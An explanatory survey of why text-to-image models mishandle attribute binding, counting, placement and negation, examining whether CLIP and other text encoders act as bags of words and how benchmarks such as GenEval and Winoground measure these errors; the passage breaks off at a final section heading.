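# What text-to-image errors in binding, counting, placement and negation reveal about text encoders

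## What goes wrong in the images, and where could the error arise?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. In most of these models, one neural network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and a second, the image generator, turns those vectors and random noise into an image. Developers usually take an existing text encoder and freeze it, meaning its weights don't change while the generator trains. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 are all built roughly this way.

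Such models can produce near-photographic scenes and still get simple arrangements wrong. Four errors recur:

- Attribute binding, which means giving each property to the right object. The prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere", and the image shows a blue cube and a red sphere, or two red objects.
- Counting. The prompt is "four apples on a table", and there are five.
- Spatial relations. The prompt is "a dog to the left of a bicycle", and the dog stands on the right.
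- Negation. The prompt is "a street with no cars", and cars line the kerb.

Developers have known about some of these errors from early on. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the data sheet for the first Stable Diffusion, lists "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example of a prompt the model handles badly. The usual explanation is that the text encoder is at fault, especially CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match captions with images and which supposedly treats a caption as an unordered bag of words. *oboro* (2025), a paper on training an image model with limited data, gives a mild version of this explanation, saying that T5, an encoder trained only on text, can interpret the same prompt more accurately than CLIP. Whether the explanation is right depends a good deal on what the text encoder passes to the image model.

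### One prompt through the system

Take "a red cube left of a blue sphere" and the first Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into a sequence of word pieces, or tokens. In the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe a vocabulary of 49,152 lower-case pieces, with a marker before the text and another after it. Common words tend to stay whole, while rarer ones are broken up. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate that T5's tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions.

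The text encoder then uses a transformer, a network whose layers let the vector for one piece take in information from the others, to give every piece a vector. In CLIP, each vector can take in information only from earlier pieces. The vector for "cube" can therefore carry information about "red", but not the reverse, and "sphere" comes late enough for its vector to draw on the whole phrase. The resulting vectors are the prompt's token embeddings. CLIP also produces a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole caption. It does this by passing the final-layer vector at the end marker, which has access to everything before it, through one more linear step. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the token embeddings but not the pooled embedding.

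The image generator starts from random noise and works on a compressed grid instead of pixels, a method from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). In Stable Diffusion, the grid for a 512 × 512 image is 64 × 64, with four numbers in each cell. A convolutional network called a U-Net estimates how much of the grid is noise, the sampler removes part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, 50 times in CompVis' own evaluation. A separate decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. During training, the U-Net receives real images with noise added and predicts that noise. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the true noise, z_t the noisy grid at step t, and c the token embeddings. It has no separate term for putting the right colour on the right object or drawing the right number of apples, so these affect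 the loss only as far as they help to predict the noise.

The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention, the operation by which each region of the image being drawn reads from the token embeddings:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each image region has a query (a row of Q), and each token has a key and a value (rows of K and V); d is the length of a key. Attention compares the region's query with every key, the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. A region where a cube is forming should give most of its weight to "cube" and "red" and very little to "blue".

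But nothing in the formula makes it do so. The formula doesn't include the order of the words, so if the tokens are shuffled and each keeps its vector, every region gets exactly the same average. Word order therefore reaches this kind of generator only if the text encoder has put it into the vectors. The same is true of the pairing of "red" with "cube", unless the generator has learned to work out the pairing from word order.

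Newer generators are mostly diffusion transformers, which replace the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 3, which Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) present in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the text vectors and image patches form one sequence, and each attends to the other. Alibaba's Qwen-Image works the same way, according to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). The text vectors change from layer to layer inside the generator, whereas the U-Net's cross-attention uses a fixed set. A diffusion transformer can therefore process some of the language itself, which makes it harder to separate language processing from image generation.

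Not all image models use denoising, either. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, and then decodes the pieces into pixels, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

### CLIP, T5 and language models

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, and its training is contrastive. Take a batch of N images with their captions. The image encoder gives image i a vector u_i, the text encoder gives caption j a pooled vector v_j, and the similarity score between them is the cosine of the angle between the two. Training raises the score of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. For image i the loss is

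−log [ exp(cos(u_i, v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u_i, v_j)/τ) ]

where τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply differences count. A mirror-image loss applies to each caption, and the final loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used 400 million image-caption pairs and batches of 32,768, so each image has to pick out its own caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

How demanding this task is depends on the wrong captions. If one caption in the batch describes a red cube and a blue sphere and the rest describe dogs, weddings and kitchens, a list of the words is enough to find the match. The arrangement of the words would matter only if the batch contained a hard negative, a wrong caption that differs from the true one by a small change such as a swap of two colours, and a random batch rarely does. This is the main reason to suspect CLIP before any test, but it is not proof, since a network can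 learn more than its training strictly requires.

The CLIP paper also uses the phrase "bag of words", but to describe a training baseline. Radford and colleagues first trained a transformer to predict captions word for word. It learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing prediction with the contrastive objective made that baseline another four times more efficient. The text encoder in the Stable Diffusion models is a transformer that receives the words in order, so any bag-of-words behaviour in it is learned.

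Google's T5 was trained only on text, with tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering, whereas CLIP's text encoder was trained jointly with an image encoder (*Demystifying Flux Architecture*, 2025). T5's vectors must hold enough information about a sentence for another network to produce the right text from them, and many of those tasks depend heavily on who did what to whom.

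The latest models use a large language model as the text encoder, or a vision-language model, which also accepts images. The generator takes as input the encoder's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token. Qwen-Image-Edit uses only those from the final layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, according to *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026), while *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a model that joins hidden states from several layers, as FLUX.2 does. Some developers also put an instruction before the prompt. In one experiment, *i1* (2026) used an instruction to describe colour, quantity and spatial relationships, then discarded the instruction's vectors and kept only the prompt's.

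| System | Source of the text vectors | What the image generator reads |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | CLIP | Mainly one CLIP image vector, predicted from the caption |
| Stable Diffusion v1 | CLIP | Token embeddings |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Token embeddings from all three, plus pooled CLIP embeddings |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 | T5 token embeddings, plus one pooled CLIP embedding |
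| FLUX.2 | A language or vision-language model (Mistral or Qwen3, depending on the version) | Token embeddings |

DALL-E 2 is designed differently from the other models. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a network called the prior, which takes the caption and predicts the vector that CLIP's image encoder would give to a matching picture. A diffusion model then draws from that single vector and from the caption, which it receives through a second text pathway. Ramesh and colleagues kept this pathway in the hope that it would supply what CLIP misses, such as which colour belongs to which object, but found that it offered little help.

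How much CLIP can explain a model's errors therefore depends on the model. Findings about CLIP's single-vector summaries apply closely to DALL-E 2. They apply only indirectly to Stable Diffusion v1, because its token embeddings may hold details that the summary has lost. Esser and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 3 the token sequences because the pooled vector keeps only coarse information. The findings don't explain errors in FLUX.2, which has no CLIP encoder.

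### What a bag of words is

A representation is a bag of words if two prompts with the same words in a different order always get the same representation. Our example prompt has three such partners:

- a red cube left of a blue sphere
- a blue cube left of a red sphere
- a red sphere left of a blue cube
- a blue sphere left of a red cube

These are four different scenes. A generator that received an exact bag of words would get identical input for all four, so its images would follow the same distribution whichever prompt the user had typed. An image with one cube and one sphere can show at most one of the scenes, so the average success rate over the four prompts cannot exceed 25%, however good the generator is. The generator could still look competent on prompts where one arrangement is far more common in photographs. For example, given "yellow", "banana", "red" and "apple", it would do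 well without any information about word order.

The bag-of-words definition fits errors in binding and placement much better than errors in counting and negation, because binding and left-right relations depend on word order. The bag for "four apples on a table" still contains "four" and only one noun it could sensibly modify, so a model that draws the wrong number of apples has some other fault. The bag for "a street with no cars" still contains "no". For counting and negation, an exact bag of words loses information only when the prompt has competing objects, as in "two cats and three dogs" or "a cup and no plate".

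Researchers often use "bag of words" more loosely. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, define "BoWness" as a general tendency to treat an image or a text as an unordered set of concepts. The standard test gives CLIP an image, its true caption and a caption with the colours swapped, and checks which caption scores higher. The captions can tie even if their vectors are quite different, because two different vectors can lie at the same angle from the image's vector. The text encoder may therefore keep a distinction that the comparison with the image misses, in which case it is not a bag of words in the strict sense.

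### Four places to look

Developers disagree about which network is responsible when a model arranges objects correctly. *SeFi-Image* justifies its choice of a language-model encoder by citing the encoder's ability to handle counting, spatial reasoning and relations between several objects. Black Forest Labs' product announcement for *FLUX.2* (2025) credits the vision-language model with world knowledge and context, and the image transformer with spatial relationships and "compositional logic".

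When the image is wrong, or appears to be, there are four possible sources:

1. The text encoder leaves the structure out, and its vectors don't record which colour goes with which object.
2. The vectors contain the structure, but in a form that the image generator cannot use.
3. The generator receives usable structure and still draws the wrong thing.
4. The judge model, the automatic system that decides whether an image satisfies its prompt, has made a mistake.

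An image alone doesn't show whether an error arose in the encoder or the generator. Comparing Stable Diffusion 3 with earlier versions doesn't settle it either, because both components changed together. In principle, they can be chosen separately. Google's Imagen, whose layers *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes, combined a T5 encoder with a U-Net generator. But separating their effects takes an experiment that changes one component and keeps everything else fixed.

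Researchers can test whether the encoder omits the structure, without using images, by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that answers questions such as "what colour is the cube?" from the frozen encoder's vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues ensure that no pairing of colour and object appears in both the training and the test data, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising pairs. They also probe encoders deliberately trained to behave as bags of words, which gives a baseline for what a probe can extract from such vectors. If a probe clearly beats this baseline on new pairs, the encoder has not omitted the structure. Failure is weaker evidence, because the information might be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

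A successful probe doesn't show whether the generator can use the information the probe recovered. Researchers can test this by changing only the form of the vectors, for instance by placing a small linear map between a frozen encoder and a frozen generator. A linear map cannot add information about the prompt that the vectors lacked, so if the images improve, the vectors must already have contained the structure, but in the wrong form for the generator. Koishigarina and colleagues test the same idea without generating images, by applying a linear map to CLIP's matching of captions with images.

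Testing the generator means holding the embedding fixed and intervening on the drawing, for example by pushing cross-attention towards the right words during denoising. These interventions usually rely on outside information about which colour belongs to which object, so a corrected image shows that the generator can draw the scene, but not that the embedding described it. Spingarn and colleagues instead remove information from the embedding. They replace each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences in which the word has the same position. The result, a position-tagged bag of words, keeps each word's meaning and position but nothing about its neighbours. If the images are as good as before, the generator was not relying on anything else in the original vectors and must be working out the arrangement itself.

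Finding an automatic judge's errors requires people to mark a sample of the same images. A second automatic judge is cheaper, and Spingarn and colleagues, who use the vision-language model Gemma-3, report its agreement with Qwen3, but two models may make the same mistakes. The riskiest judge for this subject is CLIP, whose similarity score many papers use to measure how well an image fits its prompt. If CLIP scores a caption and its colour-swapped version alike, it will accept an image with the colours swapped, and the score will not reveal the error under study.

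## How are the errors measured, and which of them remain?

A model's error rate depends on which prompts researchers use and on who or what judges the images. DrawBench, T2I-CompBench and GenEval, which date from 2022 and 2023, set the pattern for later tests.

### Three ways to judge an image

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia et al., 2022) introduced Google's Imagen and DrawBench, a list of 200 prompts. Some prompts are about colours, counts or positions, and others are about things like rare words and misspellings. Human raters compare images that two models made from the same prompt. They choose which look better and, separately, which fit the prompt better, or they call it a tie.

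A preference test compares two models without measuring either one's error rate. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) used such a test on the DrawBench prompts. The paper's system checks an image against its prompt and then edits or redraws it. Raters compared its final images with those the same generator made in a single attempt. They preferred the system's images for fit to the prompt 54.1% of the time, with ties counted as half, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result could have been the same whether both systems satisfied nine prompts in ten or only one in ten.

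Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced the raters with automatic judges in *T2I-CompBench*, a set of 6,000 prompts. Each category has its own judge:

- For attribute binding, a visual question-answering model (a network that takes an image and a question) gets one question per object. For "a green bench and a red car", it has to say whether there is a green bench and whether there is a red car. The score is the product of the two probabilities of "yes".
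- For spatial relations such as "left of", an object detector locates both objects and a rule compares their coordinates.
- For other relations, such as one person speaking to another, the score is CLIP's similarity between the whole image and the whole prompt.

The 2025 extension, *T2I-CompBench++*, has 8,000 prompts. It adds counting, which it scores with the object detector, and relations such as "in front of", which need an estimate of depth. The benchmark scores each category with a different method, so the scores aren't on a common scale. A model with 0.6 for colour and 0.3 for position isn't necessarily twice as good at colour.

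*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) marks each image as a pass or fail. It has 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counting (two to four of the same object), colour, position, and colour attribution, which tests binding by giving each of two objects its own colour. A model's overall score is the average of its pass rates in the six categories.

Take the GenEval prompt "a photo of a white toilet and a red apple". The judge works in three steps:

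1. An object detector, trained on the COCO collection of everyday photographs, outlines and labels every object it recognises. If it finds no toilet or no apple, the image fails here.
2. The judge cuts out each object and blanks the background. CLIP compares the cut-out with a list of colour names and picks the closest.
3. The image passes if the toilet is white and the apple is red.

One image that Mun and colleagues tested failed at the last step because CLIP classified the apple as pink. When they later gave the image to GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, the model classified it as satisfying the prompt.

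For position prompts, the judge checks where the objects are instead of what colour they are. It compares the coordinates of the two bounding boxes, the rectangles the detector draws around the objects. It requires a minimum offset between them and allows only limited overlap. This works for a dog beside a bicycle, but it can reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes overlap heavily.

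### How far the scores can be trusted

When GenEval was released, its ratings matched human judgment on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human annotators all agreed. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still held in *GenEval 2*, using images from eight models released since 2022. Each model generated an image for each of the 553 prompts, and six of the models did so again from longer, rewritten versions. Three people annotated each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total. They judged separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so a dog with two faces could still count as a dog. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images, and the majority decided the rest.

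| Model | GenEval's own score | Human score | Human score, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

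GenEval's score is within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google's Nano Banana). Papers often claim progress based on a gain of only two or three points. The error also changes the ranking, because Bagel scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on GenEval but more than five points lower in human evaluation.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The judge stays the same while the images change, until they no longer resemble its training data. In their example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus. The detector found the bus but labelled the toothbrush a bird, with a confidence of 0.43, so the image failed. In COCO's photographs, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or in people's hands, and things in the sky tend to be birds. Stable Diffusion 2.1's images were less likely to be misjudged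 this way because they looked more like the photographs.

The close match for older models is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the table compares averages. An image that the judge wrongly passed cancels out one it wrongly failed. When it was released, GenEval could be wrong about one image in six and still produce nearly the right total.

Most of GenEval's rejections of recent models' images now seem to be mistakes. It rejected 24.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures, whereas people rejected only 6.9%, so at least seven in ten of its rejections must have been wrong. Mun and colleagues found a similar error rate when they had GPT-5.5 check 227 of EPIC's images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct, with shares of 89% for position, 85% for counting and 83% for colour attribution. GenEval had rejected 22.5% of all EPIC's colour-attribution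 images, but if GPT-5.5 is right, it should have rejected fewer than 4% of them.

I would not lean on that last number too heavily, because GPT-5.5 is itself an automatic judge and nobody checked its verdicts against people's.

EPIC also keeps revising an image until its own checks pass or its budget runs out, so the images GenEval rejects from it are more likely to be correct than those it rejects from a typical model. The audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't measure how many wrong images GenEval accepted.

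GenEval uses CLIP to judge colours, although CLIP is itself suspected of causing the errors. The procedure avoids most of this circularity by giving CLIP one object at a time, with the background blanked out, so CLIP only has to name a colour and never has to match two colours with two objects.

GenEval can still misjudge colours. Kamath and colleagues point out that its detector struggles to mask the background of objects with holes, which distorts the colour estimate. That may be why GenEval marked one of EPIC's images as wrong, classifying a green tennis racket as brown. A generator that uses CLIP's vectors might also draw the boundary between two colours where CLIP does, and GenEval's CLIP-based colour check would then miss those errors. The risk is greater in T2I-CompBench where it uses CLIP to score relations, because CLIP compares the whole image with the whole prompt and may miss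 that the speaker and the listener have swapped roles.

### What prompt rewriting changes

The last column of the table shows how much a model's score can depend on the wording of the prompt. In prompt rewriting, a language model expands the user's prompt before the image model receives it. The judge still compares the image with the original prompt.

One of GenEval's prompts is "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave". Kamath and colleagues used a rewritten version that is almost a hundred words long. It gives each object several sentences and adds a layout that the user didn't ask for. A green bus with a glossy finish and empty seats is parked on the left, a purple microwave sits on a flat surface on the right, and the two don't overlap.

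With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image all get a human score of 94.8% or higher, which leaves little room for distinguishing them with GenEval. FLUX.1-dev gains the most, from 73.1% to 95.3%, although neither its text encoders nor its generator changed. The generator could therefore draw most of the scenes it had been getting wrong, but this doesn't prove the encoders were at fault. The longer text may be easier to encode, but it also specifies layout details that would otherwise be left to the generator, and it may look more like the detailed captions in the model's training data.

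CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so the models that use it lose the end of many rewritten prompts. Kamath and colleagues found that the missing text mostly describes style.

### GenEval 2

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from templates. Kamath and colleagues measure each prompt's length in atoms, where an atom is a single object, attribute, count or relation. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. There are 100 prompts for each length from three to ten atoms. The vocabulary consists of 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), the numbers two to seven, six spatial relations and three verbs. The templates combine these mostly at random, which produces scenes that are rare in photographs, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. A generator can't get these scenes right just by drawing the usual arrangement.

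The automatic score, Soft-TIFA, uses a visual question-answering model, Qwen3-VL. It gets one question for each atom, and p_i is the probability it gives to the correct answer for atom i. For a prompt with N atoms, there are two ways to combine the probabilities:

Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

Soft-TIFA (geometric) = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Kamath and colleagues give the example of an image that FLUX.1-dev drew for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", a prompt with seven atoms. The scoring model gave a probability of 0.99 to each of five atoms: the bicycles, their colour, the cows, their material and the position. It gave the counts 0.00000008 for "four" and 0.00000005 for "three". The arithmetic mean of the seven probabilities is 0.71, roughly the share of atoms that are right, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

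The geometric mean is stricter because it multiplies the probabilities, so five good atoms can't make up for two that are almost certainly wrong. It is still more lenient than a person who fails the whole image over a single mistake. If nine of an image's ten atoms have a probability of 1 and the other has a probability of 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.63, although the image is almost certainly wrong. The geometric score is therefore not the percentage of images that are right. Partly because of this leniency, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets a geometric score of 44.6, although people accept only 31.0% of its images.

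Given one image that people accepted and one that they rejected, the geometric score ranks the accepted one higher 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which asks the same model a single question about the whole prompt, does so 92.4% of the time. VQAScore also became less accurate on image models released after the judge, another case of benchmark drift, which affected Soft-TIFA less. Soft-TIFA is clearly weak on verbs. Across FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it gave verbs such as "chasing" an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0.

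### What people found

People also marked half of GenEval 2, atom by atom. The best result came from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, which got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The scores by type of atom, from the original prompts, show where the errors are:

| Type of atom | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 55.1 | 88.4 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
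| Attributes | 30.4 | 68.3 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Counts | 22.3 | 55.6 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Positions | 11.7 | 37.0 | 60.2 | 70.2 |
| Verbs | 17.8 | 44.4 | 71.1 | 86.7 |

Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image almost always draw the right objects and usually give them the right attributes. They get the count wrong roughly three times in ten, and the position wrong between three and four times in ten.

A model can get most atoms right and still fail most prompts, because a prompt succeeds only when all its atoms are right. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, a three-atom prompt would succeed 0.853³ = 62% of the time, a five-atom prompt 45% and a ten-atom prompt 20%. The average over all eight lengths would be 38%, close to the 35.8% that people found, so this effect explains most of the gap between 85.3% and 35.8%.

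The longest prompts do worse than multiplication predicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of atoms right, so multiplication predicts success on 60% of three-atom prompts, 43% of five-atom prompts and 18% of ten-atom prompts. People accepted 58%, 42% and 4%. Long prompts contain more of the difficult atoms, but that isn't enough to explain the drop. One ten-atom prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants", which has three objects, three attributes, two counts, a verb and a position. Multiplying Gemini's rates for these gives 0.990³ × 0.914³ × 0.701² × 0.867 × 0.702, or about 22%, compared with the 4% that people accepted across ten-atom prompts.

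So each atom seems to get harder as the scene includes more things. The evidence is thin, since each model had only about 50 marked images at each length, and 4% is two images. It also fits either explanation of the errors, because a text encoder might mix up more words in a longer prompt, and a generator might make more mistakes when it has more objects to draw.

### Scores from 2026

Mun and colleagues ran GenEval 2 on newer open-weight models. FLUX.2-dev got a geometric score of 42.1, about twice the 21.1 that Kamath and colleagues had reported for FLUX.1-dev. By type of atom, it scored 96.0 for objects, 95.1 for attributes, 65.5 for counts, 73.8 for positions and 51.1 for verbs. The smaller FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 34.2 overall and did slightly better on positions (75.1) but worse on counts (57.6).

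Qwen-Image does not seem to have improved. Kamath and colleagues scored the original version at 33.8. For a later version, Qwen-Image-2512, Mun and colleagues measured 31.3 on 240 of the prompts, and Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, measured 32.6. Small differences between papers mean little, because the judge and the random seed can differ. Mun and colleagues used a larger Qwen3-VL as the judge in at least some of their tests. When they repeated the test on FLUX.2-Klein-9B with five random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

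The leading commercial models have faced a harder test. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, from the Australian National University and the design company Canva, wrote 801 prompts with the help of AI and aimed for the hardest they could find. One asks for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. Another asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. On the strict score, an image counts only if it meets every hard requirement:

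| Model | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 10.4 | 9.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2 pro (Black Forest Labs) | 2.7 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 1.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

These error rates don't represent everyday use. Nano Banana, which is the same model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scores 5.5% here, whereas people accepted 93.1% of its images on GenEval and 31.0% on GenEval 2. The categories are also broader than their names suggest. "Quantity and precision" includes exact angles and readings on a ruler, and "spatial and 3D reasoning" includes perspective drawing.

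Hu and colleagues also show that asking a judge model directly about a difficult image is unreliable. On 117 hard questions, their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people only 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the judge first had to mark the evidence, for example by drawing a box around every die, and a program then did the counting. Hu and colleagues left out images in which the judge couldn't mark the evidence properly. This happened more often with weaker image models, so their scores rest on fewer images and may be too generous.

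Rewriting helps on this test too, but only for some kinds of prompt. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, was on prompts that need a calculation, like the one with the dice, because a language model can work out which numbers the dice should show and write them into the prompt. Quantity and precision rose from 13.2 to 24.3, while spatial and 3D reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall, so scores reported "with rewriting" in different papers may not be comparable.

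The highest scores came from language models that wrote code. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a web page whose script draws the picture, and it scored 40.5 overall and 40.8 on quantity and precision. A script can use a loop to draw exactly 35 objects, and image generators have no equivalent. But GPT-6 Astra is also much better at reasoning and had access to the internet, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to drawing with code. Its pictures also looked worse than those of the best image models.

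### Error by error

Colour binding has improved the most. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) used 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of error and had people judge the images. SDXL bound colours correctly on 40% of the prompts, while FLUX.1-dev and three models from the Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 families did so on 93% to 97%. Shape and texture are harder to bind, and FLUX.1-dev succeeded on 60% of the shape prompts and 43% of the texture prompts. Binding errors also remain in crowded scenes. Kamath and colleagues report that many of the attribute errors in GenEval 2 come from prompts where different objects have different attributes.

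Even the strongest models still miscount, and their measured accuracy depends heavily on the prompts. FLUX.1-dev got 55.6% of the counts right in GenEval 2, where the numbers go no higher than seven. On Hayes and colleagues' counting prompts, all five of their models scored zero. Yet a generator can often produce the right number given enough attempts. EPIC raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's counting score from 57.6 to 85.0 by checking its images with a detector and then editing or redrawing them, up to a limit of 32 images per prompt.

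Placement has improved from a very low base. In GenEval 2, people judged 11.7% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's placements correct and 70.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's. Hayes and colleagues found lower rates on their own prompts, from 10% for SDXL to 50% for FLUX.1-dev.

Negation is the error these tests measure least. According to the comparison by Hayes and colleagues, neither DrawBench nor T2I-CompBench++ covers it, and the templates of GenEval and GenEval 2 don't include "no" or "without". On the negation prompts in FineGRAIN, SDXL and both Stable Diffusion 3.5 models succeeded 46% of the time, FLUX.1-dev 25% and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 18%. None of the newer models did better than SDXL on these prompts, although they had more than doubled its score for colour binding.

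## Does CLIP's text encoder treat a caption as a bag of words?

Researchers can test CLIP without generating images, because it scores how well any caption fits any image. Most of the evidence for the bag-of-words explanation comes from tests in which CLIP chooses between captions with the same words in a different order. Later studies examined the caption's vector on its own and found more structure than the matching tests had suggested.

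### Matching captions with images

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, collected 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions. In one of them, the first caption is about some plants surrounding a lightbulb, and the second is about a lightbulb surrounding some plants. Write s(C, I) for the score a model gives to caption C with image I. The test has three measures:

- The text score is the share of examples in which each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
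- The image score is the share in which each caption scores higher with its own image: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
- The group score is the share in which all four comparisons come out right.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32, a small version) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

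A text encoder that treated captions exactly as bags of words would do worse than guessing. It would give two captions with the same words the same vector, so they would tie on every image and both favour the same image, and the example would count as a failure on all three measures. Nearly identical vectors would produce something like CLIP's results. Both captions would usually favour the same image, which keeps the image score low, while the choice between captions would depend on small differences and look like guessing. However, this pattern isn't peculiar to CLIP, since every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a lower image score than text score, including models that process the image and the caption together.

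CLIP does best on a group of 26 examples with some of the shortest and simplest captions, where its text score is 80.77, slightly above the human score of 76.92. Some pairs in this group have identical words, such as "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire". In others the words change form, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", so a list of the words is enough to tell the captions apart. CLIP's text score is 22.75 on the 233 examples that move verbs, adjectives or prepositions.

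Some Winoground examples are difficult for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical text. CLIP also does worse on longer captions. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested four versions of CLIP on the same examples and found an average text score of 47.2 for captions of up to five words and 18.5 for captions of more than ten.

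Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a larger test with simpler captions in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. Their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 cases, most of them based on labelled photographs from the Visual Genome collection. The attribution test gives CLIP a photograph and two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task is feasible, since another vision-language model, BLIP, got 88%.

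In the relation test, the captions differ in who does what to whom, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP averaged 59% across the relations. It did slightly better on verbs (61%) than on spatial relations (56%), and it got 49% on "to the left of" and "to the right of". These two relations make up almost two-thirds of the test cases, and none of the models got more than 52% on either.

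The order test has one correct caption and four scrambled ones, so guessing gets 20%. CLIP chose the correct caption 46% of the time on images from COCO and 59% on images from Flickr30k. An exact bag of words could only guess, because a caption and its scrambled versions contain the same words. CLIP's text encoder therefore isn't strictly a bag of words, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose paper reported these results and popularized the description, say the models have little or no preference for correct word order.

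### Why contrastive training tolerates it

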